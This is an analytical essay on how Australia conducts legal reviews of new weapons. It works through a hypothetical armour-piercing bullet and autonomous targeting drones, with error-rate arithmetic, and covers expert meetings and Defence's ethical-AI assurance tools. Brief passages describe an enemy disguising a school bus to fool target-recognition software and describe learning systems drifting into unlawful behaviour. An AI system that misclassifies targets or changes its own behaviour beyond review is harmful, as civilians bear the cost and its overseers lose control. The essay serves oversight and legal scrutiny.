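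Article 35(3) forbids weapons that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must have all three qualities, and very few conventional weapons come close. The test is much narrower than its heading in the released Defence pages, "Not Harm the Natural Environment", which on its own would rule out almost any large bomb. Defence's list also includes a 1976 convention with nearly the same wording, except that "or" replaces "and". That convention covers only the deliberate manipulation of natural processes for hostile purposes, such as causing an earthquake or a flood, so its lower threshold doesn't apply to an ordinary warhead.

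The role of the public conscience is less clear. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, holds that where no treaty applies, people still have the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice affirmed in 1996 that the clause still applies, and the 2002 article makes it the last category for a reviewer to consider. But neither the 2005 form nor Copeland's four steps include it as a separate item. A lawyer who wanted to use it would need evidence of what the public conscience is, and opinion polls, UN resolutions and religious teaching can disagree. The clause seems more useful as a reason to look harder at a weapon that disturbs people than as a test that could rule out a weapon on its own.

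Copeland's account and the released Defence pages agree less closely on the rules of targeting. Copeland writes that a traditional review normally leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to commanders and users, but the Defence pages cite the Protocol's articles on proportionality and precautions beside the tests for weapons. Both could be right if the reviewer asks whether a commander can obey these rules when using the weapon, but does not judge any particular attack. That approach works when a person chooses the target. Defence added a part on new technology to its 2024 review guide for weapons that choose their own targets.

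### What a reviewer can conclude

The book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes three possible outcomes of a review. A weapon may be lawful in its normal use, lawful with limits on how forces use it, or unlawful in all circumstances.

A reviewer may also lack the information to decide whether a weapon would be unlawful. This delays the determination that Article 36 requires the state to make. The weapon ought to wait in the meantime, since Defence's instruction requires the review before a weapon enters service. Buchan argues, in the context of AI, that technical experts bear the burden of satisfying the reviewer, and that strict conditions or refusal should follow if they cannot. Conditions are a reasonable response to missing evidence only if they restrict the weapon to circumstances in which it has been tested.

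The written advice needs to list national policy restrictions separately from legal ones so that a commander can tell them apart. If the government decides not to use a lawful weapon in towns, a later government can reverse that decision, but it cannot change a limit that comes from the Protocol.

Legal approval also gives limited protection, because a court or another government could later disagree with the Australian reviewer. The drafters of Article 36, whom Massingham quotes, accepted that a state's own determination "is not binding internationally".

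Conditions have to reach the people who write doctrine (the forces' general guidance on how to fight), training courses, technical manuals and rules of engagement. The public part of Defence's instruction on weapons does not specify who must pass them on. A permanent limit, such as a minimum safe distance, belongs in the weapon's manual and in training, where every user will see it, while a limit that depends on the place or the enemy belongs in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. Commanders and lawyers write those rules much later, perhaps years after the review.

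The link between those two dates is probably a legal adviser. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make such advisers available to commanders, and an adviser who helps to draft rules of engagement can look up the review. In 2016 the directorate listed better access to its database of reviews, and a search function for it, as possible improvements. The search function matters because a condition that the adviser cannot find will not get into the orders.

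### A new rifle bullet from start to finish

A bullet is a good example because the shooter chooses every target. Suppose the Army's standard round no longer penetrates modern body armour at 300 metres, and a manufacturer offers a replacement with a hardened steel tip that sticks out of a copper jacket.

The ammunition is a weapon, and it is new to Australia. The rifle that fires it may be older than the 2005 instruction, which applied to weapons that Defence developed, acquired, adapted or modified after 1 June of that year. Some lawyers argue that older weapons are presumed lawful unless evidence shows otherwise. The bullet has no such presumption, so the project team supplies the facts. Soldiers will use it against enemy combatants up to 600 metres away, and Defence wants it because the current round fails against armour.

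The 1868 declaration does not prohibit the bullet, which contains nothing explosive or inflammable. Nor does the protocol on undetectable fragments, since steel and copper show up on an X-ray. The 1899 declaration on expanding bullets is harder to apply. One of its examples of a forbidden design is a bullet whose hard envelope does not entirely cover the core, and this bullet's jacket leaves the steel tip exposed. Read literally, the declaration could therefore prohibit it. But the example follows a general description of bullets that "expand or flatten easily", and the drafters were thinking of soft lead, which spreads out on impact, unlike a hardened steel tip. Most lawyers would probably want to know what the bullet does in the body before they decide.

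Laboratories test a bullet by firing it into blocks of gelatine, which slow it roughly as muscle does. Suppose that at 300 metres the new bullet travels 15 centimetres into the block and then turns sideways, as ordinary military bullets tend to do. At 30 metres it hits much faster, and the copper breaks apart after 8 centimetres and damages a wider area. The present bullet also breaks up when fired from 30 metres, but only after 12 centimetres. If the manufacturer supplied results only for 300 metres, the reviewer should ask for results at shorter range, because soldiers will also fire this bullet across a room.

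She now has to decide whether breaking apart counts as expanding or flattening, and how early it must happen to count as "easily". The declaration gives no figure for this. She also has to weigh the worse wound at close range against the better penetration at long range. One careful lawyer might approve the bullet because it differs only a little from the present one, while another might ask for a thicker jacket because the close-range effect does nothing to defeat armour. If reviewers approve each new bullet because it is only slightly worse than the last, wounds can become much more severe over several generations.

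The shots from a fixed rifle spread roughly in proportion to distance, so if they fall within a circle 35 centimetres across at 300 metres, they will spread over about 70 centimetres at 600, which is wider than a person's chest. Some shots will miss a standing soldier even if the aim is perfect. The bullet still isn't indiscriminate by nature, because the shooter directs each shot at somebody, but a miss at 600 metres in a busy street endangers other people. The law sets no maximum spread, so the reviewer has to judge what is reasonable for a rifle, probably by comparing the bullet with similar ammunition.

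The steel tip may also endanger bystanders, because a bullet that passes through armour may also pass through the wall of a house and hit the family behind it. Police forces often choose expanding bullets for this reason, since they are more likely to stop inside the first person they hit. But expanding bullets also cause more severe wounds, and the 1899 declaration bans their use in war. The bullet easily passes the environmental test, because a small copper and steel bullet cannot cause damage on anything like the required scale.

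A plausible result is approval with conditions. The Army could then issue the bullet only for the rifles and barrel lengths tested, because a longer barrel would make it faster and could make it break up more. The ammunition manual and the rules for supplying units should state this condition. Training should warn soldiers that the bullet passes through walls. For an operation in a town, the rules of engagement might limit long-range fire when civilians are nearby, or the commander might keep some of the older ammunition. If the manufacturer changes the jacket, Defence would need to repeat the gelatine tests and show the lawyer the results.

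### The missing Australian example

Australia does not appear to have published a review of any actual weapon. Australian Defence Magazine reports that Copeland has carried out legal reviews for Defence for more than fifteen years, but does not name the weapons. The Protocol does not require states to publish their findings, and Buchan explains that they often classify reviews for national security reasons.

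Massingham judged in 2016 that Australia had one of the more robust systems in the world. She based this on the instruction, its form and what the directorate told her about its practice. Her judgement therefore covers the procedure, but not how strictly Australian lawyers apply the tests, for example whether they would have accepted the bullet that breaks apart at 30 metres.

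## Reviewing a weapon that selects its own targets

The lawyer who reviewed the rifle bullet did not have to consider whom the Army would shoot with it, because reviewers presume that the person who fires a weapon will obey the law, and a court can try that person for breaking it. When a weapon selects its own targets, nobody chooses the target at the moment of firing, so the reviewer cannot rely on an operator to choose lawfully.

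Sanders and Copeland explain the difference with a heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires it, the reviewer applies only the standard tests and leaves aside the rules on sparing enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and on taking constant care of civilians. If the same gun defends a position by itself, she has to examine each of those rules in detail. The gun and its ammunition are unchanged, so they would pass the standard tests just as easily. The gun would pass even the test for indiscriminate weapons, because its software can point it at a specific target, though that target may be the wrong one.

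One objection is that the targeting judgement remains the commander's, because she still decides to switch the weapon on. Buchan comes close to this view. He keeps the usual steps of a review and thinks that commanders, who know the battlefield, are usually the best judges of distinction, proportionality and precautions. But he also expects the reviewer to find out whether a weapon makes those rules harder to obey and, if so, to warn the commander. His example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects targets by programmed criteria. In tests, it tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for the commander, who could hardly discover them herself during an operation. Buchan and Copeland therefore disagree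 mainly about whether this examination needs its own step, and less about what the reviewer should examine.

Copeland argues in his thesis that a weapon that selects its own targets needs more than the traditional review, because that review does not consider the rules on the use of force in detail. He begins with the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used it against their opponents' supply convoys, and that it could attack without a data link to its operator. Once such a drone is out of contact, nobody can correct its choice of target, so any check on that choice has to come earlier.

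### The functional review step

Copeland proposes an extra step, the functional review, which examines the weapon's software and only those functions that targeting law governs. In his Lieber Institute article, he says it can come before the standard tests or, if a state has added AI to an existing weapon, after them. He lists eight elements and illustrates each with a hypothetical gun that defends a military base by itself.

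The reviewer starts with the rules that apply to the gun's job. People may approach the base on foot, so the gun has to tell an attacker from a farmer, and from an attacker who is surrendering. She then sets the standard the gun must meet for each task. This is probably the hardest element, since no treaty supplies a figure. Next she describes where the gun will stand, because a fenced base in an empty desert presents different problems from a base beside a market road. She obtains the technical and test data and uses it to analyse the legal risk of each task in each place. That analysis helps her decide how much human control the gun needs. Beside the market road, she might insist that a guard approve every burst of fire. She also confirms which people are responsible for what the gun does. Finally, she looks for remaining doubts about whether the gun is reliable and predictable, and whether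 anyone can explain its choices.

Copeland wants reviewers to test these functions in realistic scenarios that vary terrain, weather and the tactical situation. Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix, with a row for each legal task and entries for the conditions. The row for distinguishing military objectives from civilian objects would cover light, smoke, the sensor's distance from the object, and whether the ground is open or built up. In their example, a drone recognises a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The lawyer would then recommend restricting how the drone does this task. Engineers can use the same matrix much earlier, as a list of what the system must be able to do.

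Reviewers can run the cheaper tests first. Sanders and Copeland describe a proposal by Copeland and Reynolds to start with the code, move to simulation and finish with physical trials. If an early stage exposes a weakness, the developer can improve the software or program it to refer that decision to a person.

Reading the code may tell a reviewer very little about a neural network, a kind of AI whose behaviour comes mostly from its training data. Buchan notes that even the developers can't always explain what such systems do, and writes that a good test record without an explanation may be "more luck than judgement". The reviewer then has to rely mainly on statistics from trials.

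The reviewer also has to decide how much of the machine to examine. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system, because an unbroken chain connects its detection of a rocket to the interception. Sanders and Copeland would look at the vehicle or the communications system only so far as it enables or restricts the weapon's autonomy. For example, if a person can cancel an attack only by radio, the reviewer needs to know how often the radio fails.

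Software that doesn't fire weapons can raise the same questions. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, where the army considers them easier to hit. People decide whether to attack, but the system's purpose makes harm to families and neighbours likely. Buchan therefore wants the legal review to require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike and to remind commanders that they could wait until fewer civilians are present or use a smaller weapon.

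Australia has partly adopted Copeland's proposal. He says the part of the 2024 review guide on new technology is based on the functional review. In March 2024 he wrote that the ADF would test the new step over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by about March 2026. Its results would be more useful than further argument about the method, since the ADF is one of the few armed forces known to have tried it.

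### A worked example: ten targets among a thousand objects

The figures in this example are invented. A drone searches an area that contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military and the rest are civilian tractors, buses and vans. Its software detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others as military. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 9.9 civilian ones, so about half the vehicles it flags are civilian. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the software classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, because it correctly ignores about 980 civilian ones.

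Now suppose the commander sends the same drone to a smaller area with the same 10 military vehicles among only 100.

| | Wide area | Small area |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the area | 1,000 | 100 |
| Military vehicles | 10 | 10 |
| Correct nominations | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong nominations | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of nominations that are correct | 49% | 91% |

The software is identical in both columns. The results differ because the smaller area contains fewer civilian vehicles for it to mistake for targets. To estimate how often the drone will attack the wrong thing, a reviewer therefore needs to know the ratio of civilian to military objects as well as the two error rates. That ratio depends on where the commander sends the drone.

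The commander may not know this either. If intelligence reports 10 military vehicles in the small area but 8 have left, the drone correctly nominates 1.9 vehicles on average and wrongly nominates about 1, so about a third of its nominations are wrong. If all 10 have left, every nomination is wrong. The share of wrong nominations also rises during a successful attack, though more slowly, because each military vehicle destroyed leaves a smaller proportion of military vehicles for the next drone.

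If the developer tests the software on 300 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below. With an error rate of 1%, the software would still get through 300 vehicles without a mistake about one time in twenty. A 1% error rate made half the nominations wrong in the wide area, so this test is not enough to show whether the drone is fit to search there.

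To get 91% of its nominations right in the wide area, the drone would need an error rate of about one in 1,100. An error-free test would have to include about 3,300 civilian vehicles to show this with the same confidence. The trials must also be independent, so 300 pictures of one bus from a single flight are closer to one trial than to 300.

### What the reviewer can require

The reviewer can use this arithmetic to reduce the errors without waiting for better software. She can restrict the drone to areas with few civilian objects and require recent intelligence that the targets are still there. She can also approve it only against objects that civilians seldom own, such as tanks, if tests show that the software mistakes fewer things for them.

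She can require a person to confirm each nomination. Suppose the person rejects nine out of ten wrong nominations and accepts all the right ones. About one wrong nomination then remains alongside 9.5 right ones in the wide area, which is almost as good as in the small area. However, the person probably sees the same blurred picture that caused the software's errors, and may reject far fewer than nine out of ten. The developer therefore ought to test the person and the software together, at the speed they will have to work at.

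The reviewer can also insist on particular evidence. She needs the two error rates separately for each kind of terrain and weather, because an overall accuracy figure is of little use. She also needs the number of independent trials and a description of every error. The descriptions matter because mistaking an ambulance for a military lorry is more alarming than mistaking a parked civilian lorry for one.

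If the evidence still falls short, Buchan's strict conditions include using the system only in defence, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control the whole time it operates. The Australian guide allows for such conditions, since a review can find a weapon generally lawful "but with the following employment considerations". Commanders and officials must then put those considerations into practice once the weapon is in service.

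### How the review can go wrong

A functional review depends on test data that resembles the place where the force will fight. Buchan warns that developers may train AI on incomplete, limited, artificial or biased data, which may make the system behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Testing with the same kind of pictures used in training will not reveal this weakness, however many trials the test includes.

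An enemy can also create conditions that no developer tested. In one of Buchan's examples, an attacker alters the appearance of a school bus so that the software identifies it as a military transport. The attacker gains if the other side kills children or stops trusting its own weapon. Testers can try tricks like this, but not ones that nobody has invented yet. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* accepts that reviewers can hardly foresee every situation an autonomous weapon will meet, and describes how to test such software as an unsolved problem.

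If a project team's use case is only that the drone will attack "military vehicles in a range of environments", the reviewer doesn't know which terrain to put in the matrix or how many civilian vehicles to expect. She can refuse to continue until the team is more specific. If she does continue, the easiest course is to use the conditions the developer has already tested, but the approval will then cover those conditions instead of the ones the commander needs.

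Even with good data and an exact use case, the reviewer has no legal threshold against which to judge the weapon's target selection. Sanders and Copeland start from the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. On their reading, the tribunal required a "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. They add that a state may hold a machine to a higher standard for ethical and policy reasons, and that it would still need to work out what "reasonable" means for a machine.

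It is unclear whether the drone in the small area meets this standard. On average it wrongly nominates about one civilian vehicle for every ten military ones. One lawyer could say that a 91% chance of being right amounts to a reasonable belief about each target. Another could answer that the commander knows beforehand that roughly one attack in eleven will hit a civilian vehicle, and that an error she expects differs from an honest mistake. The second lawyer might want to count the expected errors as civilian harm when weighing proportionality. Australia's 2002 paper left open whether to do so.

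A common reply is that human soldiers have no numerical threshold either. No army measures how often its recruits mistake civilians for fighters and dismisses those who exceed a set rate, such as 1%. Soldiers also get tired, frightened and sometimes angry, and software doesn't. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, rejecting it because nobody can say how many mistakes are permitted could lead to more civilian deaths.

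This seems right as far as it goes, since the lack of a number is not a sufficient reason to reject every autonomous weapon. But reviewers have never had to measure soldiers, because they presume that soldiers will obey the law. Training, discipline and the threat of prosecution support that presumption, and none of these works on software. A soldier's misjudgement is also usually his own, whereas a flaw in a recognition program is present in every copy, so several hundred munitions may make the same mistake on the same day. And once a state has measured an error rate, its lawyers can't ignore it.

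The reply also suggests comparing the software with people as a practical standard. The developer could show trained operators the same pictures, under the same time pressure, and count their errors. If the operators wrongly flag 3% of civilian vehicles and the software flags 1%, the reviewer has a reason to approve it for that task. The comparison is fair only if the operators can do what they would in reality, including waiting and looking again. The review guide, or the policy behind it, could at least specify how much better the software must be than the operators.

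### When the weapon or its surroundings change

Copeland also proposes reviewing a weapon throughout its life cycle, in informative, determinative and governance stages. According to the list of contents on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site, his book covers an early self-assessment, testing before the decision on legality, later certification for particular environments and operations, and a "functional re-review". Certification would suit the drone in the example, since Defence could approve it for one kind of area and extend the approval when tests justify it. A re-review can also be narrower than the original review, because updating the target-recognition program doesn't change the wound that the warhead causes.

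Sanders and Copeland think a review in the field, building on the work done before the weapon entered service, could deal with small operational changes, while bigger ones, such as adding machine learning, may need analysis at the strategic level of government. Buchan accepts that a commander and her legal adviser can review some weapons in the field, but thinks that with AI they may lack the technical knowledge and have no expert to consult. A sensible compromise would be to let the adviser in the field tighten conditions but not loosen them, since wrongly tightening them means the force misses an opportunity, while wrongly loosening them may kill civilians.

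Buchan also expects the final review, before the weapon enters service, to be more streamlined if the earlier ones went well. This makes sense for a shell, whose design has settled by then. But software often changes shortly before delivery, so the version that enters service may not be the one the developer tested. The final review should therefore at least confirm that the two versions are the same, or repeat the tests.

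Buchan's rule that only a material change calls for a new review is hardest to apply to systems that go on learning in service. He warns that they can pick up new behaviour, including unlawful behaviour, at any point in their life, so even thorough testing beforehand has limits. If a drone adjusts its recognition software slightly after every flight, no single adjustment is a material change, but a hundred together may be. A reviewer can avoid the problem by approving the weapon only on condition that it does not learn while in use. Engineers would instead retrain the software at their base on data from the flights and release a new version every few months, which the lawyers could compare with the last one. The force would adapt more slowly, and may object to that if the enemy changes its camouflage every week.

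The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. If an enemy begins to move its ammunition in civilian vans, the drone's earlier tests no longer reflect the conditions it will face. Buchan's rule concerns changes to the weapon, means or method of warfare, so it might not cover this. Sanders and Copeland would include it, because they want the review to continue whenever the system has to interpret data unlike the data on which it was first reviewed. Under their approach, someone has to notice the difference, probably by comparing the targets the drone nominates with what people later find on the ground.

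It is unclear whether states do anything like this. Article 36's *LAWS and A36* (2016) notes that the ICRC advises states to revisit a review if new evidence emerges after a weapon is deployed, and that nothing suggests they follow this advice. The campaign group also found little evidence that national reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. It was advocating a ban when it wrote this ten years ago, and states keep most of their reviews secret. The lack of evidence therefore only weakly supports its argument, but it also gives other states no reason to trust the reviews.

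### The expert meetings

The expert meetings that Australia has convened since 2023 have dealt with many of these problems. State representatives, academics, people from industry and organisations such as the ICRC attended the meeting in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. To prepare for it, researchers read every written submission that states had made to the Geneva talks between 2013 and 2023. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, reports that the states' positions on legal review had hardly developed in that time. The researchers sorted the submissions into six themes and 18 discussion points, which the meeting expanded into 30 non-binding "elements of possible good practice".

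The participants assumed that states would need legal reviews whatever the Geneva talks produced. Under a new treaty, a state would have to check whether the treaty covered a weapon, and without one it would have to check the weapon against existing law. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, the meeting also concluded that more transparency and information sharing were key to spreading legal reviews and building trust between states.

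Most of the difficult questions remained open. Sanders and Cavdarski list the challenges that participants identified, including how much a reviewer needs to know about the setting in which the weapon will operate, what kind of modification requires a new review, and where the review ends and a legal adviser's ordinary advice during an operation begins. The meeting's report, which Buchan quotes, gives a partial answer to the last question. Several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which the reviewer had approved the weapon, including the expected threat and the command arrangements, so that they could tell whether they were outside those conditions and needed a further review, or needed only advice.

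The Strategist reported beforehand that the second meeting, in April 2024, would aim to formalise a list of guiding practices. Experts from eight states attended, namely Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes them as part of a community of "like-minded" states. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, was absent, as were Israel, Russia and China. Agreement among the eight would therefore leave out some of the countries whose practice matters most.

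The meeting covered eight themes, including the security of autonomous weapons against interference, the mix of experts that a review needs, and the difference between reviewing a weapon and reviewing a method of using it. Another was the definition of key terms, which suggests that the participants did not yet share a vocabulary. The organisers dealt with the list of good practices separately from the meeting's report.

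The third meeting, in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025, seems to have been mainly an exchange of information. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that government experts spent the first day presenting their national practices, and that the meeting also covered what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support them.

The themes from the three meetings do not include an agreed error rate, a minimum number of trials or a rule for weapons that learn in service. This is understandable, since a figure that suits a gun on a warship would be useless for a drone over a town, and governments may not want to reveal how well their weapons perform. Governments could still agree on what evidence a reviewer should always receive, such as both error rates for each environment and the number of independent trials behind them. The companies that write the software hold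 much of that evidence, and the role of industry was one of the themes of the 2024 meeting.

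## Obtaining legal and ethical evidence from the developer

A lawyer who reviews a drone's target recognition needs its test results, its training data and a list of its known failures, and the company that wrote the software usually holds all of them. The treaty duty to review weapons falls on the state, so the company need not hand anything over unless its contract says so. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) is probably the fullest public attempt in Australia to write such a contract requirement. Defence released the report in February 2021. It offers project teams three tools: a checklist, a matrix of ethical risks, and a plan in which the contractor sets out how it will assure Defence that its software is lawful and ethical.

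### The Canberra workshop

The method came out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019, which 104 people from 45 organisations attended. Defence's science and technology group ran it with Plan Jericho, an Air Force initiative, and Trusted Autonomous Systems, a Defence research centre that works with companies and universities. Attendees came from Defence Legal, the ICRC and manufacturers such as BAE Systems, Boeing and Thales.

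The 104 participants sat at eight tables, most devoted to one use of AI in Defence, such as attack or logistics. Only 56 used the online platform, where they typed ethical claims, attached sources for or against them, and voted. They entered 84 claims and 227 pieces of evidence, which ranged from Wikipedia pages to peer-reviewed papers. The organisers kept a claim if more than 80% of voters agreed with it, more than 11 people had contributed, and it had at least three pieces of evidence with a high enough combined score. After consulting Defence officials and comparing the results with existing ethics frameworks, they arrived at 20 topics in five groups, which they call facets.

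| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Training people to understand AI; who is in command |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Proof that the AI works; integration with other systems and with operators; what operators can see of its reasoning; human psychology; how far to rely on it; its confidence in its own advice; recovery from failures |
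| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Australia's own capability; safety; suppliers; testing; misuse and other risks; required steps before an action; personal data of Defence staff |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Recognising protected symbols and signs of surrender; calming a conflict |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explaining decisions; keeping records that auditors can check |

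The law facet covers too little for a weapons reviewer. Its two topics leave out proportionality and distinction, such as telling a military lorry from a civilian one, although the accompanying text mentions both principles. This is probably because topics were chosen by votes and evidence scores, and a rule that every lawyer takes for granted may attract little debate. A team that worked through only the 20 topics could therefore miss some of the first questions the reviewer will ask.

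Devitt and colleagues call the data patchy and say the facets came from a single workshop. They also state that the report does not represent an official position of Defence or the views of the Australian Government. Devitt declared that she was chief executive of the company that licensed the online platform, which Defence used free of charge.

In its announcement, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) presented the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then the Air Force's head of capability, suggested applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed ones.

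### The checklist and the risk matrix

Suppose a company is developing a drone whose software recognises armoured vehicles. The checklist has six steps for the company's team. First, the team describes the military setting in which Defence will use the software. Second, it explains what kinds of decision the software supports. Third, it explains how the software works with its operators and what protects it against misuse. The last three steps are to explain which ethical frameworks the team is using, bring in experts, and choose suitable methods of testing.

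The first two answers are the most useful to a reviewer because together they describe the intended use. But the checklist sets no minimum level of detail, so an answer as vague as "military vehicles in a range of environments" would complete the step.

Workshop participants considered whether software that gives advice should also report its confidence. Devitt and colleagues add that this report also has to cover whether the object belongs to any category the software was trained to recognise. A network trained only on tanks and buses may have to classify a combine harvester as one or the other, and may label it a tank with a high confidence score. The score doesn't show that the object is unfamiliar, so the developer needs some other method of detecting such objects. A reviewer therefore learns more from a test on unfamiliar kinds of object than from a test on another thousand pictures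 of tanks.

The ethical risk matrix is a register with eight columns, and the team fills in one row for each activity. The table below shows those columns as rows. Its middle column gives the report's example, slightly shortened, and its last column gives an invented example for the drone.

| Column | Published example | Invented entry for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Train the software to recognise armoured vehicles |
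| Ethical issue | Unjust biases in the algorithm | Software mistakes farm machinery for armoured vehicles |
| Risk | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate bias and remove it | Add pictures of farm machinery, retrain, test on new flights |
| Timeline | First and second quarters | Before the prototype trial |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, e.g. more support from stakeholders | Fewer than one wrong nomination per 1,000 civilian vehicles |
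| Assignee | Stakeholder #1 | Head of data collection |
| Status | 50% complete | Retrained, new flights due in May |

The published row would fit almost any software, whereas the invented one gives a lawyer a specific failure, a test, a person to call and a figure to dispute.

The instructions for the risk column are a more serious weakness. The team estimates the risk "to the project objectives" of leaving an issue unaddressed, not the risk to people. A rare error that kills a farmer might not delay the project, so the team could rate it low in good faith. The published outcome, more support from stakeholders, also concerns the project's success rather than people's safety. A second risk column for harm to civilians and to the force's own soldiers would correct this with very little extra work.

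### The contractor's plan

The third tool is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), in which a contractor describes how it will assure Defence that its AI software meets the government's legal and ethical requirements. Devitt and colleagues drafted it as a "data item description", a contract form that specifies a document the contractor must deliver.

Under the draft, the contractor has to describe:

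- the surroundings in which the software must work and the decisions it will make or support
- how it works with human operators, and the safeguards against misuse
- the ethical frameworks and the legal and ethical experts the company is relying on
- the aims and methods of its legal and ethical tests, and the design milestones at which it will run them
- how it will manage and monitor its subcontractors
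- what it expects from the government
- how it will derive the training of operators and maintainers from the legal and ethical analysis
- how it will answer the five facet questions

The contractor must also supply a table showing where the plan meets each requirement. If the contract calls for a working group on legal and ethical assurance, the plan must set out the group's aims, members and meetings.

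A project team cannot tell from the report when it needs a LEAPP. The report requires one for programmes whose ethical risk assessment is "above a certain threshold" but does not define the threshold. The matrix has ratings such as "High" but no scale for assigning them. Elsewhere the report reserves the LEAPP for "larger programs", but size alone would be a poor trigger, since a small company can write target-recognition software for a cheap drone. It would be simpler to require a plan for any software that proposes or selects targets, whatever the contract is worth.

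The LEAPP is meant to inform an Article 36 review. The contractor delivers a plan that shows the project office which legal and ethical tests the company intends to run, and Defence uses this information to plan its own work, including the review. If the plan for the drone has no test flights over farmland, a lawyer can ask for some before the company has spent its testing budget. However, the words "Article 36" appear in the report's description of the LEAPP but not in the draft form, so a project officer who copied the form into a contract might never learn that Defence Legal should receive the plan.

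The draft obliges the contractor to describe its tests, but not to hand over the results, the error rates or the pictures that the software got wrong. Those would have to come through other parts of the contract. The LEAPP also ranks below four other plans, including the one for testing. If the main test plan budgets for 300 civilian vehicles but answering the legal question takes about 3,300, the contractor could presumably test only 300.

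The draft was unfinished. It carries a notice that nobody has approved its content for official use, and its list of applicable documents includes an unnumbered placeholder for an Australian Defence framework on ethical AI. The plan was to send the form to Defence and industry for comment before considering it for contracts.

### An imagined command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. It examined an imagined system that would let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles, based on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada built together. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, a job that might otherwise take about 68 people. The study assumed that Allied IMPACT had been developed enough to deploy, with added features such as monitoring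 the operator's mental workload.

The study took three months and the equivalent of one full-time person. It involved reading documents, interviewing six specialists, watching a demonstration in December 2020 and then examining the imagined system under each of the 20 topics. It included seven hypothetical scenarios, developed where the risk seemed serious. Two of the six interviewees were Devitt and Shanahan themselves, and Devitt was also the lead author of the method, so the people testing the method already knew it well.

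One of the main findings concerned accountability. The imagined system can recommend an action while showing little of how the recommendation was reached, whereas an operator in an ordinary headquarters can assume that a chain of people has checked a proposal. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence work out when it would be fair to hold operators and commanders accountable for decisions made with such a system. They also recommended better training and a policy on the data used for AI, but did not have time to check thoroughly what Defence already had in these areas.

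The study found that software that shows a busy operator less information may hide something she needs. She may also think of a better plan than the ones the software offers and have no way to choose it. The study advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm is not always the most helpful to a decision-maker. One component of Allied IMPACT leads the operator through nine steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before she can release a weapon. The study raised questions about how such a tool would interpret policies, what would happen when two policies conflict, and whether a person should be able to override it.

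The most worrying finding for a weapons reviewer is that the whole system is extremely difficult to test exhaustively, because different countries built its components and even close allies do not fully disclose how theirs work. An Australian contractor could write an excellent LEAPP for its own component and still be unable to explain what an American component does with the output. Joint projects under AUKUS may have the same problem. An Australian form can't solve it, because the partners would have to agree on what evidence to share.

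The study found the method comprehensive and effective for thinking about ethical risk. It proposed adding a glossary, a guidebook with examples for each tool, three or four set questions for each topic, and a rating from 1 to 3 so that teams could concentrate on the topics that matter for their system. The study used only parts of the checklist and did not use the matrix or the LEAPP. It therefore shows that the topics help a thoughtful analyst find good questions, but it could not show whether the method gets evidence from a company, because no company or contract was involved.

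### The Athena AI targeting aid

The other application involved a real product. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, an article with the same title as the workshop report, describe how a small Australian company developed Athena AI. The software examines a scene for civilians, protected symbols such as the red cross, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator to people and objects that forces may not target.

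A former ADF legal officer supplied scenarios in which somebody has to make a difficult decision with limited intelligence. Academics, Defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, and the team used them to work out what the screen should show and which rules the software had to apply. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then held workshops on how to express the law and the rules of engagement in code. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months to account for the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts.

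The engineers also used a worksheet from the Open Data Institute to think about biased data and wrong labels. They entered the risks they found in an ethical risk matrix, with an action, a date and a responsible person for each. The team used the matrix as intended, checking at every milestone whether it had reduced each risk, removed it by a design choice, or still had to watch it. A reviewer who could read successive versions of the matrix would learn a lot about what worried the developers.

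A reviewer would probably find the record of each software version most useful. The company can trace every neural network to its training data, its settings, its results on video not used in training, and the standard it had to meet. A lawyer could use these records to compare two versions after an update. However, Roberson and colleagues do not publish the results or the standards, and they report no outcome of an Article 36 review. Defence scientists and university researchers were still carrying out independent evaluation.

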